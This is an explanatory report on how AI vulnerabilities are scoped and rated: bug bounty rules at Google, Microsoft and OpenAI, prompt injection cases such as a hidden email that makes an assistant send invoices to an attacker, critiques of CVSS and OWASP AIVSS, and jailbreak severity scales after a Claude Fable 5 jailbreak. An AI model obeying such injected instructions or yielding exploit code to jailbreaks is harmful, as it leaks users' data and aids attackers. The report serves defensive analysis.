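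In October 2025, Google moved AI reports into a separate program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but heise online's *Google* reports that Google accepts prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account. Both can be correct if Google pays for the results of an injection rather than the injection itself. Qualifying results include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and lastingly manipulating the victim's AI environment.

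One of Google's examples resembles the LayerX attack that Anthropic declined to fix. According to heise online, a planted Google Calendar entry that opens smart shutters or switches lights on and off would qualify. LayerX's attack also used a calendar event, but a far more dangerous one. Anthropic held the user responsible for granting the permissions, whereas Google's example qualifies even though the user had presumably connected the shutters to the assistant.

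The maximum reward depends on what the attacker achieves and which product is affected. Reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data earn up to $20,000 for flagship products such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for standard ones such as AI Studio. Reports of attacks that leak sensitive data earn up to $15,000 for either type of product. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise the total to $30,000.

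Google asks people to report bad content through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour. That need is a good reason to collect reports through the buttons, since a researcher's screenshot often isn't enough to reproduce a failure, but it doesn't justify leaving the reports without a severity rating or a reward.

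### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI has separate bounty programs for security and safety. The security program covers access to features or data beyond a user's permissions. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's earlier view that model problems are unsuitable for a bounty because they can't be "fixed directly". OpenAI partly reversed this position in March 2026, when it opened the safety program, which pays for agent hijacking and some other AI problems. Staff can move a report from one program to the other, so researchers don't lose out by choosing the wrong one.

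The safety program also accepts reports of agents performing other harmful actions, if the report shows "plausible and material harm", and reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about OpenAI's reasoning systems. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programs for jailbreaks involving specific dangers such as biological weapons. Anthropic has its own program for jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

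That exception could cover some attacks that depend on the victim's belief, but the second condition is hard to meet. A researcher can suggest blocking images from unknown sites to stop a leak, but has no equally specific fix to suggest for a model that can be made to write a false sentence.

### One report under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in an email assistant. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the recipient clicks a button to summarise it. In 40% of attempts, the assistant then sends the recipient's latest invoices to the attacker. The table shows how each company would probably treat this report if the flaw were in its own product, and what would change if the attack had a different result.

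| Result of the attack | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends invoices to the attacker | Important | In scope, up to $15,000 before bonuses in Gmail | Right category, but below the 50% threshold |
| Makes the assistant remember the attacker's company as a trusted supplier | Important or no severity | In scope as lasting manipulation | Possible, if the report shows material harm |
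| Puts the attacker's bank account number in the summary | Content-related issue, no severity | Product feedback, no reward | Case by case |
| Changes only the researcher's own chat | Not eligible | Usually out of scope | Usually out of scope |

Microsoft's rating for the first result depends on whether clicking the summary button counts as user interaction. The bug bar gives clicks as an example of interaction, which suggests a rating of Important. But Microsoft scored EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, even though the victim had to type a question, which takes at least as much effort as clicking a button. If Microsoft took the same view here, the vulnerability would be Critical, and the reward for a complete report of information disclosure in the consumer version would rise from $6,000 to $12,000.

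Microsoft requires researchers to reproduce the problem on the latest version but doesn't specify a success rate. Google wants researchers to verify their findings and describe a clear threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An attack that works 40% of the time could therefore earn thousands of dollars from Microsoft or Google but nothing from OpenAI until the researcher made it more reliable.

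The planted memory is hard to place in Microsoft's bug bar. Changing what an assistant stores about someone could be a privileged action on that person's behalf, which would make it Important. If the planted memory only influences later answers, it is a content-related issue. Microsoft has warned the public about companies that use this technique, so it would be useful for Microsoft to state in the bug bar which rating applies.

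The false bank account number could cost the victim more than the stolen invoices, yet it is rated lowest of the three attacks on another person. Google pays for some attacks that enable phishing. SecurityWeek describes these as lasting injections of web code that other users see on Google-branded sites, so a wrong number in one person's summary probably doesn't qualify.

### The Russell dispute

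Security engineer John Russell's four reports about Copilot show how the boundary rule works in practice. Microsoft rejected all four, and the disagreement became public in January 2026. According to TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt, uploaded banned file types by encoding them as text, and run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

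Microsoft's decision follows fairly clearly from its published rules. The rules explicitly exclude system prompts. The file upload and the commands affected only Russell's own session, and TecnetOne's account of the case mentions no access to anyone else's data. Mynavi News reports that Microsoft gave a third possible ground for exclusion, that an attack provides only low-privilege information.

The environment exists so that Copilot can run code safely. A user who runs commands inside it is in roughly the same position as someone who rents a server and types commands on it, even though the commands sound like the most serious of Russell's findings. If the commands had escaped from the environment or reached another customer's files, Russell would have found an ordinary and probably severe vulnerability.

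Russell's best argument was a comparison with Anthropic's Claude, which he said rejected inputs that Copilot accepted. If so, Microsoft can't dismiss the behaviour as an unavoidable limitation of language models. Other researchers described the upload problem as a failure to check inputs properly, which is a familiar programming mistake. Microsoft could therefore probably fix the problem, but its rules depend on harm to other users, and this evidence doesn't show that the problem harmed anyone.

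A better argument for taking such reports seriously is that attackers combine small weaknesses. EchoLeak needed a route around Copilot's list of approved image sites, and CoSnitch needed an undocumented setting that submitted a prompt automatically. A researcher who had found only one of these pieces would have struggled to show any effect on another user. Russell's upload trick might likewise be useful to someone who could get a victim's assistant to decode a banned file.

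To deal with this, Microsoft could record small weaknesses without calling them vulnerabilities or giving them a severity level, and reconsider them when a new attack uses one. It already encourages researchers to send out-of-scope findings to the product teams. But a researcher who expects a rejection and no payment has little reason to write a careful report.

### For and against the boundary test

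The main advantage of asking whether an attack crossed a security boundary is that people can usually agree on the answer. Piao and colleagues counted how often company policies accepted or excluded each kind of AI problem. When a policy defined the problem by the guarantee it broke, as with access to another customer's data, the company accepted it in 29 of 32 cases. Companies agreed much less about prompt injection (10 accepted, 4 excluded) and harmful or insecure output (10 accepted, 12 excluded). Only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and 1 of 7 accepted hallucinations.

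The test also spares the people who handle reports from rating every false or offensive chatbot answer. Anyone can produce such answers, as the mass-produced jailbreaks at DEF CON showed, and rating them all might delay work on reports of stolen data. Piao and colleagues compare a model to a spellchecker. Nobody expects a spellchecker's maker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter.

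The comparison works well when someone deliberately asks a model for abusive text, but badly when an attacker uses the model to deceive someone else. A spellchecker that changed the account number on an invoice because of hidden text in the document would have a security problem, even if no data left the computer. Arguably this is a loss of integrity in the ordinary sense, because an outsider has altered information that the user relies on. Microsoft's bug bar gives it no severity level because the altered information is the model's output.

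Some of the reasons companies give for excluding AI reports are also weaker than others. Eight policies in the study cited a lack of demonstrable impact, which is a reasonable objection. Seven cited the fact that the behaviour was expected of a model, which explains why the failure happens, but a predictable failure can do as much damage as a surprising one.

The excluded problems are common. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in a public database to companies in their study, and 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overstates how common these harms are compared with data thefts that attract little attention. Many of the incidents also had no attacker, so a bounty for security researchers may be the wrong way to find them.

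Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors track content problems through dedicated channels, rather than bounty programs, and share the data with outside researchers. That would help, but staff would still have no common way to decide which content problem to fix first. Vendors could keep the boundary test to decide what counts as a vulnerability, and give attacks that deceive other users, such as the false account number example, a separate severity rating. The rating would be based on how many people are likely to see the false output, how many would act on it and how much they could lose.

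## CVSS applied to AI, and the OWASP extension for agents

Vendors rate the same vulnerability report differently partly because each writes its own bug bar. CVSS is meant to avoid this by giving everyone a single formula. But raters who apply it to AI attacks often have to guess at the inputs, and the main attempt to extend it to agents creates new problems.

### Fifty-six attacks with similar scores

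*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight in each of seven groups: jailbreaks by attackers who can inspect the model's internals, jailbreaks by attackers who can't, prompt injection, evasion (altered inputs that mislead a model), membership inference, model extraction and poisoning.

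They rated every attack under four schemes: CVSS, OWASP's general Risk Rating, SSVC (a set of decision trees) and DREAD (an older scheme that covers damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability).

The two researchers thought experts might need months or even years to do all this by hand, so they had three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rate the attacks independently. The researchers averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded the result, and checked the models' reasoning themselves.

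They then measured how much the ratings differed from one attack to another. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For factors with named values, such as those in CVSS, they used entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of attacks with a given value. If 28 of the 56 attacks required user interaction, the entropy of that metric would be 1 bit. If 54 attacks had the same value, the entropy would be only about 0.22 bits, and the metric would do little to distinguish the attacks.

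Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that scores varied little between attacks, especially in schemes with fixed sets of values, such as CVSS, and that schemes with more general factors distinguished the attacks better. They concluded that existing metrics are poorly suited to attacks on language models and that the field needs new ones.

The low variation could have other causes, though. Averaging the three models' ratings removes some variation, because an attack they rate 2, 5 and 8 gets the same score as one they all rate 5. The attacks were also techniques from research papers rather than weaknesses in particular products. The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the product can do, so a rater who doesn't know the product has to assume one, and may assume much the same one every time.

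The evidence that language models make good raters is also weak. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine ordinary vulnerabilities that already had official ratings, and the models' CVSS vectors matched the official ones in seven cases. But these vulnerabilities have identifiers from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the official ratings in training. One of the two mismatches was serious. The NVD's vector for CVE-2019-9042 requires high privileges, while the models' vector requires none, which raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8.

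A jailbreak's severity score can depend on a single guess. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write something it should refuse, over the network and without special access or anyone else's help. The CVSS 3.1 score is 0 if the rater decides that this violates no security guarantee, 5.3 if they call the forbidden answer a Low loss of integrity, and 7.5 if they call it a High loss. The formula gives no basis for choosing, since the attacker received the text they asked for and no data changed.

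*SkillVetBench* (2026) evaluated "skills", add-on packages that teach an agent new tasks, and found lower scores than one might expect for the malicious ones. The average CVSS 4.0 score was 3.57 for skills containing prompt injection, 2.30 for supply-chain attacks and 1.84 for those that expose data. The highest average for any type was 4.54, for memory poisoning. By contrast, EchoLeak, which also exposed data through prompt injection, scored 7.5 or 9.3, depending on the rater.

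The benchmark's own judge, a language model, marked the data-exposure and supply-chain skills as suspicious despite their low scores. *SkillVetBench* argues that a fixed score can't capture the harm these skills do, because it comes through instructions that the agent follows later. That is plausible, but the comparison sets CVSS against a scale that the same researchers designed, so it can't show which is right.

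*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) handles missing information more carefully. It breaks attacks on a healthcare system into steps and takes the exploitability metrics for each step from a similar CVE. If no CVE matches, it adapts the values of a conventional vulnerability with similar preconditions, such as a cache that fails to keep users' data apart, and records the reason so that other raters can check the choice. However, borrowing values brings back the assumption that an exploit is repeatable. A faulty cache usually leaks data whenever the right conditions occur, but a prompt injection may fail under identical conditions.

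### How far human raters agree

Using people instead of language models wouldn't necessarily make the scores consistent. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, most of whom use it at work. Each person used version 3.1 to rate four problems in ordinary software, not AI, so the results show how much raters disagree even about familiar cases.

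Participants disagreed about User Interaction when rating two forms of cross-site scripting, an attack that gets malicious code into a web page. In the "reflected" form, the victim has to click a crafted link, and 76% of participants chose Required. In the "stored" form, the attacker plants the code on a website and waits for people to visit the page. For this form, 58% chose Required and the rest chose None. The participants' agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect.

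Stored cross-site scripting is probably the closest conventional equivalent of EchoLeak. In both, the attacker plants something and waits for the victim to do something routine. In its official examples, FIRST rates User Interaction as Required for stored cross-site scripting because the victim has to navigate to the page. By the same reasoning, asking Copilot a question should count as user interaction under version 3.1, although Microsoft and the NVD both chose None.

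Agreement on Scope was just as poor. For each of the five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined Scope, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. One participant said asking ten people would get you "10 coin tosses". Scope is also one of the two metrics on which Microsoft and the NVD rated EchoLeak differently.

Using the official documentation while rating made people more accurate, but more experience with CVSS didn't. About 30% of participants had never read the documentation. The typical assessment took five minutes, which leaves little time to look up how FIRST treats an unusual case.

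In the follow-up nine months later, 59 people rated two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Counting people this way makes individual ratings look slightly less consistent than they were. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different level.

The survey also included two missing protections that make other attacks easier but do no damage on their own. Participants disagreed about whether CVSS should cover such cases. One admitted to choosing Physical as the attack vector only to force a Low score. Someone rating a leaked system prompt could easily do the same, by deciding how serious it feels and then choosing metrics that produce a matching score.

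### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) keeps the CVSS score and adds points for what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 would be released in 2026, but as of early December, v0.8 still appears to be the latest version.

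The idea behind the OWASP extension is sensible. OWASP gives the example of a database vulnerability with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, work out what the data means and email it to a competitor.

A rater starts with a CVSS 4.0 Base score, because OWASP advises against using version 3.1. The rater then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. The table shows the criteria for scores of 0 and 1.

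| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its environment | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions |
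| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies a lot, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Keeps memories across sessions |
| Identity | Uses one fixed account | Can take on other roles or cross between customers |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | Has a fixed configuration | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

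The next input is a threat multiplier, which depends on whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability. It is 1.00 if attackers are using it, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the vulnerability is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. The last input is a mitigation factor of 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The calculation is:

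- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. It would fill the whole gap if every agent factor were 1 and the vulnerability were under active attack. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

### The tool-misuse example

OWASP works through ten examples. In the first, an attacker types malicious instructions into an internet-facing agent that can generate code and reach internal systems. The agent follows the instructions and infects those systems.

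OWASP gives this a CVSS score of 9.4. Eight of the ten factors score 1, while persistence and self-modification score 0.5, so they sum to 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, which brings the final score to 9.9 with no mitigation.

The arithmetic is correct, but the CVSS vector seems wrong. It sets User Interaction to Active, although the only person typing in this scenario is the attacker, whose own actions don't count as user interaction. With User Interaction set to None, the CVSS 4.0 score would be 10.0, which is the maximum, so the ten factors would have no effect.

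This doesn't look like a typo, because OWASP explains the same choice in its last example, where an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over a long conversation until the assistant gives inaccurate results. OWASP chooses Active there because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". But it applies the metric correctly in the deepfake example, where it counts the involvement of the chief executive the attacker deceives.

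The mistake matters much more in the goal-manipulation example. OWASP's CVSS score is 2.1, but setting User Interaction to None would raise it to 6.3 and raise the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6. A rater could defend setting it to Passive because the inaccurate results harm nobody until another person uses the assistant, but OWASP doesn't make that argument.

The factors are also open to dispute. OWASP gives the goal-manipulation example the maximum value for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state". But its rubric reserves that value for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their own prompts and settings. Using 0.5 would lower the score from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium).

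In the deepfake example, OWASP gives the maximum rating for autonomy, tools and opacity to the system the attacker uses to impersonate someone, rather than to a vulnerable product. Those ratings may fairly describe a dangerous attacker, but the resulting score can't help a company decide which of its own products to fix.

### Testing the formula

The table shows AIVSS scores for different combinations of CVSS score and factor sum, with the default threat multiplier and no mitigation.

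| CVSS score | Factor sum of 3 | Factor sum of 6 | Factor sum of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 |

The most serious problem is in the last column, where a minor vulnerability (CVSS 2.0) in a highly capable agent is rated Critical, and the five-point difference between CVSS scores of 2.0 and 7.0 shrinks to about 0.6. With a factor sum of 9, the formula simplifies to 8.73 + 0.127 × CVSS, so any vulnerability with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated Critical.

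OWASP tells users to treat all scores in the same severity band as equally urgent. A company with such an agent that followed this advice would give nearly every vulnerability the same priority, which defeats the purpose of a rating. The AIVSS scores for OWASP's own examples also bunch near the top of the scale. They run from 7.1 to 10.0 and include seven Critical ratings, while the CVSS scores for the same examples run from 2.1 to 9.4 and include three.

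The row for a CVSS score of 0 is even stranger, because CVSS gives that score to problems with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. OWASP's procedure makes no exception for them. In an agent with a factor sum of 9, such a problem would score 8.7, near the top of the High band, because of the agent's characteristics rather than the vulnerability's effects.

OWASP partly accepts this. It says a large uplift on a low CVSS score means the agent's capabilities are the main danger, so the company should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of focusing on a patch. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch reliably removes, but it is wrong for an ordinary coding mistake that a patch can fix, because its severity no longer matters once it is patched.

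The score also counts some capabilities twice. OWASP tells raters to include every system the agent can reach when they rate the impact on subsequent systems in CVSS. The factors for tools, identity and other agents then add points for much the same access. In the tool-misuse example, the connection to internal development systems raises both the CVSS impact and the factor sum.

All ten factors have equal weight, so autonomy counts as much as whether an agent takes instructions in plain language. This is hard to justify for human approval. If a vulnerability has a CVSS score of 7.5, changing autonomy from 1 to 0 because users must approve actions lowers the AIVSS score by only 0.24. The reduction is the same whether users approve prompts without reading them or the prompts stop most dangerous actions.

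The non-determinism factor can give a higher severity rating to an attack that succeeds less often. An agent that obeys a malicious email every time could score 0 for this factor, while one that obeys it 5% of the time could score 1. OWASP includes the factor because unpredictable agents are harder to control, which is true. But it measures how much the agent's behaviour varies, and raters have nowhere to enter the attack's success rate.

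The threat multiplier gives too much weight to demonstrations of an exploit relative to confirmed attacks. For a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 2.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 9, the AIVSS score is 5.6 if the exploit is only theoretical, 9.0 once someone demonstrates it, and 9.2 once attacks are confirmed. OWASP argues that a demonstration of prompt injection is usually plain text that anyone can copy, so the step to a real attack is small. That is a fair point about how easy an attack is, but a company with limited staff would still want to fix a vulnerability that criminals are using before one that a researcher has only demonstrated.

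Mitigation has the opposite problem and can lower the score too much. OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, so the final score can fall below that floor. Strong mitigation reduces the tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, and even partial mitigation reduces it to 8.2, both below its CVSS score of 9.4. Partial mitigation limits any vulnerability to a maximum of 8.3, which rules out a Critical rating, and strong mitigation limits it to 6.7, which rules out High as well.

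OWASP counts a mitigation as strong only if it is effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions. A rule that stops a chat window from loading outside images might qualify, but most approval prompts wouldn't. Multiplying only the uplift by the mitigation factor would keep the CVSS score as a floor, and the tool-misuse example would score 9.8 with strong mitigation. This may give too little credit to a defence that works, but it would match OWASP's description of the system.

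OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It calls the value of 0.67 provisional, because the project's members agreed on it without data and expect to revise it as companies report how well mitigations work. It also warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they only rank vulnerabilities. A rise from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores or treat the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful.

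Despite this warning, the formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10, adds up ten rough ratings and multiplies the results. These steps make sense only if the gaps between the numbers measure real differences. CVSS has faced similar criticism for years. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier work by Spring and others, who argued that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

The ten factors would be more useful as a checklist. A rater would check whether an agent retains planted instructions, whose permissions it uses, and whether anyone could later find out why it acted. A vendor could publish the answers next to the CVSS vector, and customers could see which ones apply to their own setup.

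### Decision trees and BOD 26-04

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the CVSS score with a series of questions. Its method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses decision trees to work out what an organisation should do about a vulnerability. Each answer selects a branch, and each path ends in an action. In one common version, described in Radical Notion's *What is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)?*, the four outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act, in rising order of urgency.

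Organisations can reach different answers about the same vulnerability. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a company whose product includes another supplier's vulnerable component. If the vulnerability poses little risk to the company's product, the company may not be very concerned, while the supplier wants it patched as quickly as possible. CVSS Base scores can't express that difference. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to build their own decision trees but advises them to keep the standard questions and definitions so that they can still share answers.

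The US government now uses this approach to set deadlines. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which helped create SSVC, issued a binding directive to civilian federal agencies in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of a fix on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
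- Does the attacker gain total or only partial control of the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three of the four questions, and each agency answers the first for its own systems. Each question has two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts these into five levels.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In the catalogue, total control | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
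| Not in the catalogue, but publicly exposed, automatable and total control | 3 days |
| Most other vulnerabilities in the catalogue, and some high-risk ones outside it | 14 days |
| Lower-risk combinations, such as automatable but not exposed, with partial control | 60 days |
| None of the four risk criteria applies | Next scheduled major upgrade |

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can get a later deadline by taking a system off the internet, and gets an earlier one if CISA adds the vulnerability to its catalogue.

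These rules separate urgent from routine work much better than AIVSS does for powerful agents. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA analyzed only one large agency, where 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts agencies can meet them. The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

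The data also has gaps. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that CISA had published SSVC answers for only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers, but even a much smaller gap would leave agencies with many judgements to make.

Decision trees don't stop raters from disagreeing either. In the test by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, the language models matched all the official SSVC answers for only one of the nine vulnerabilities, compared with seven for CVSS. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in an old vulnerability. But only two of the nine mismatched answers concerned exploitation, and three concerned whether the attacker gained total or partial control, which is one of the four questions in the directive.

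For AI systems, the question about automation is the most useful of the four. It covers the attacker's whole task, so it partly accounts for user interaction without requiring a rater to decide whether a typed question counts as a click. CISA judged EchoLeak automatable and the one-click SearchLeak attack not automatable. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. That is a sensible default for prompt injection by mass email.

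When criminals are already using an attack successfully, the question about known exploitation removes the need to estimate how often the model obeys or how many victims cooperate. But it helps little with new kinds of attack. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, so this question would have made EchoLeak look less urgent when a fix could do the most good. A vulnerability also needs a CVE identifier to enter the catalogue, and many AI failures don't have one.

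The exposure question fits AI agents worst. Tenable says a system counts as publicly exposed if someone outside the agency's network can reach it at an internet address. An agent on an internal server might have no such address and still read email from strangers, which gives an attacker a way in. If the attack were automatable but gave only partial control, and nobody had yet exploited it, the agency would have 60 days to act. For agents, a better question would be whether an outsider can get text to the model.

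None of the four questions covers harm that depends on what a person believes or approves. OWASP is working on an SSVC tree for agents, as a companion to AIVSS, and could add a question about whether a person must act before the harm occurs and, if so, whether tests show that most people refuse. An approval prompt like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, would then be treated almost the same as having no prompt.

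## Scales for rating jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and wants what the model should have withheld, so no potential victim has the chance to refuse that an approval prompt would give them. The last factor in the earlier estimate of victims, the share of people who act on the output, is little use here because the attacker asked for the output in order to act on it. The harm depends on what they do with it outside the conversation.

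### Where the harm falls

User Interaction for a typical jailbreak is None, because only the attacker takes part. Impact is harder to rate. Suppose someone gets a chatbot to write a program for breaking into hospital networks. The attacker has not read or altered the chatbot's private data, or stopped its service. A hospital may later suffer all three harms, but only after the attacker picks it as a target, gets the program working and launches it. Scoring only the most direct outcome, as FIRST advises, would leave the hospital out, and the score would then depend on how the rater classes the forbidden answer. CVSS 4.0 rates the impact on subsequent systems separately, but almost any computer could be a subsequent system in this case.

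CVSS works better when the model has access to something worth attacking. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems, and argues that the same jailbreak creates completely different risks in the two. A customer who jailbreaks a support agent to open other customers' records causes an ordinary loss of confidentiality. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft similarly judges a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. The new scales are mainly for cases where the attacker uses the model's help against someone else.

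### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, after learning of their findings, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

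There was no agreed way to rate how serious the jailbreak was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts how Anthropic and the administration described it. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it, which is a reason to believe the report but doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

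Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. But Anthropic doesn't explain how much it told the other models about where to look, and confirming a known bug is much easier than finding it unaided.

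Getting past a safeguard doesn't necessarily expose anything dangerous. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, and sets them to block many tasks that are probably harmless. It calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only tasks within this "safety margin", narrow if it unlocks one harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. It rated the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor. A cautious vendor may receive more jailbreak reports than a careless one, because it blocks more harmless requests that people can then unblock.

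Overreacting to a jailbreak also has drawbacks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often.

### How CJS works

Anthropic outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft in July. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic explicitly excludes techniques that reveal a system prompt, because it publishes its own system prompts.

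The scale runs from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | Low or zero | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
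| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends partly on the quality of the output. If a model lists 100 suspected vulnerabilities and only five are real, an attacker needs expert knowledge to identify them. This lowers the score, because the model's output was supposed to replace that knowledge.

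Ease of weaponization concerns a different kind of skill, which is how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. Unlike AIVSS, this axis also raises the rating somewhat when an attack succeeds more often, as it should. However, a low score could underrate an unreliable jailbreak if a script can retry it many times and check the results with little effort from the attacker.

IT Brief New Zealand describes a middle level of discoverability for techniques that standard red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) would find. Raters could estimate discoverability from the time or money needed to find a jailbreak. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safety organisation FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for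 under $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if the researcher who found it only reports it privately, and gets the maximum score if the researcher posts it online. These scores correctly reflect the immediate danger. But if a vendor fixes the highest-rated jailbreaks first, a researcher who is tired of waiting can move a report up the queue by publishing it.

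Adding the four scores makes more sense than it might seem. Suppose the harm from a jailbreak is roughly the product of the four things the axes measure, and each extra point on an axis represents three times as much of that thing. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(G × B × W × D) = log G + log B + log W + log D

Adding points then means multiplying the underlying quantities, and a jailbreak with two more points in total does nine times as much harm. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", so the points are rough judgements rather than measured multiples.

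This reading also helps explain why a zero on capability gain ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, while a zero on any other axis does not. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no harm, however many people know about it, whereas one that is hard to find may still do some damage.

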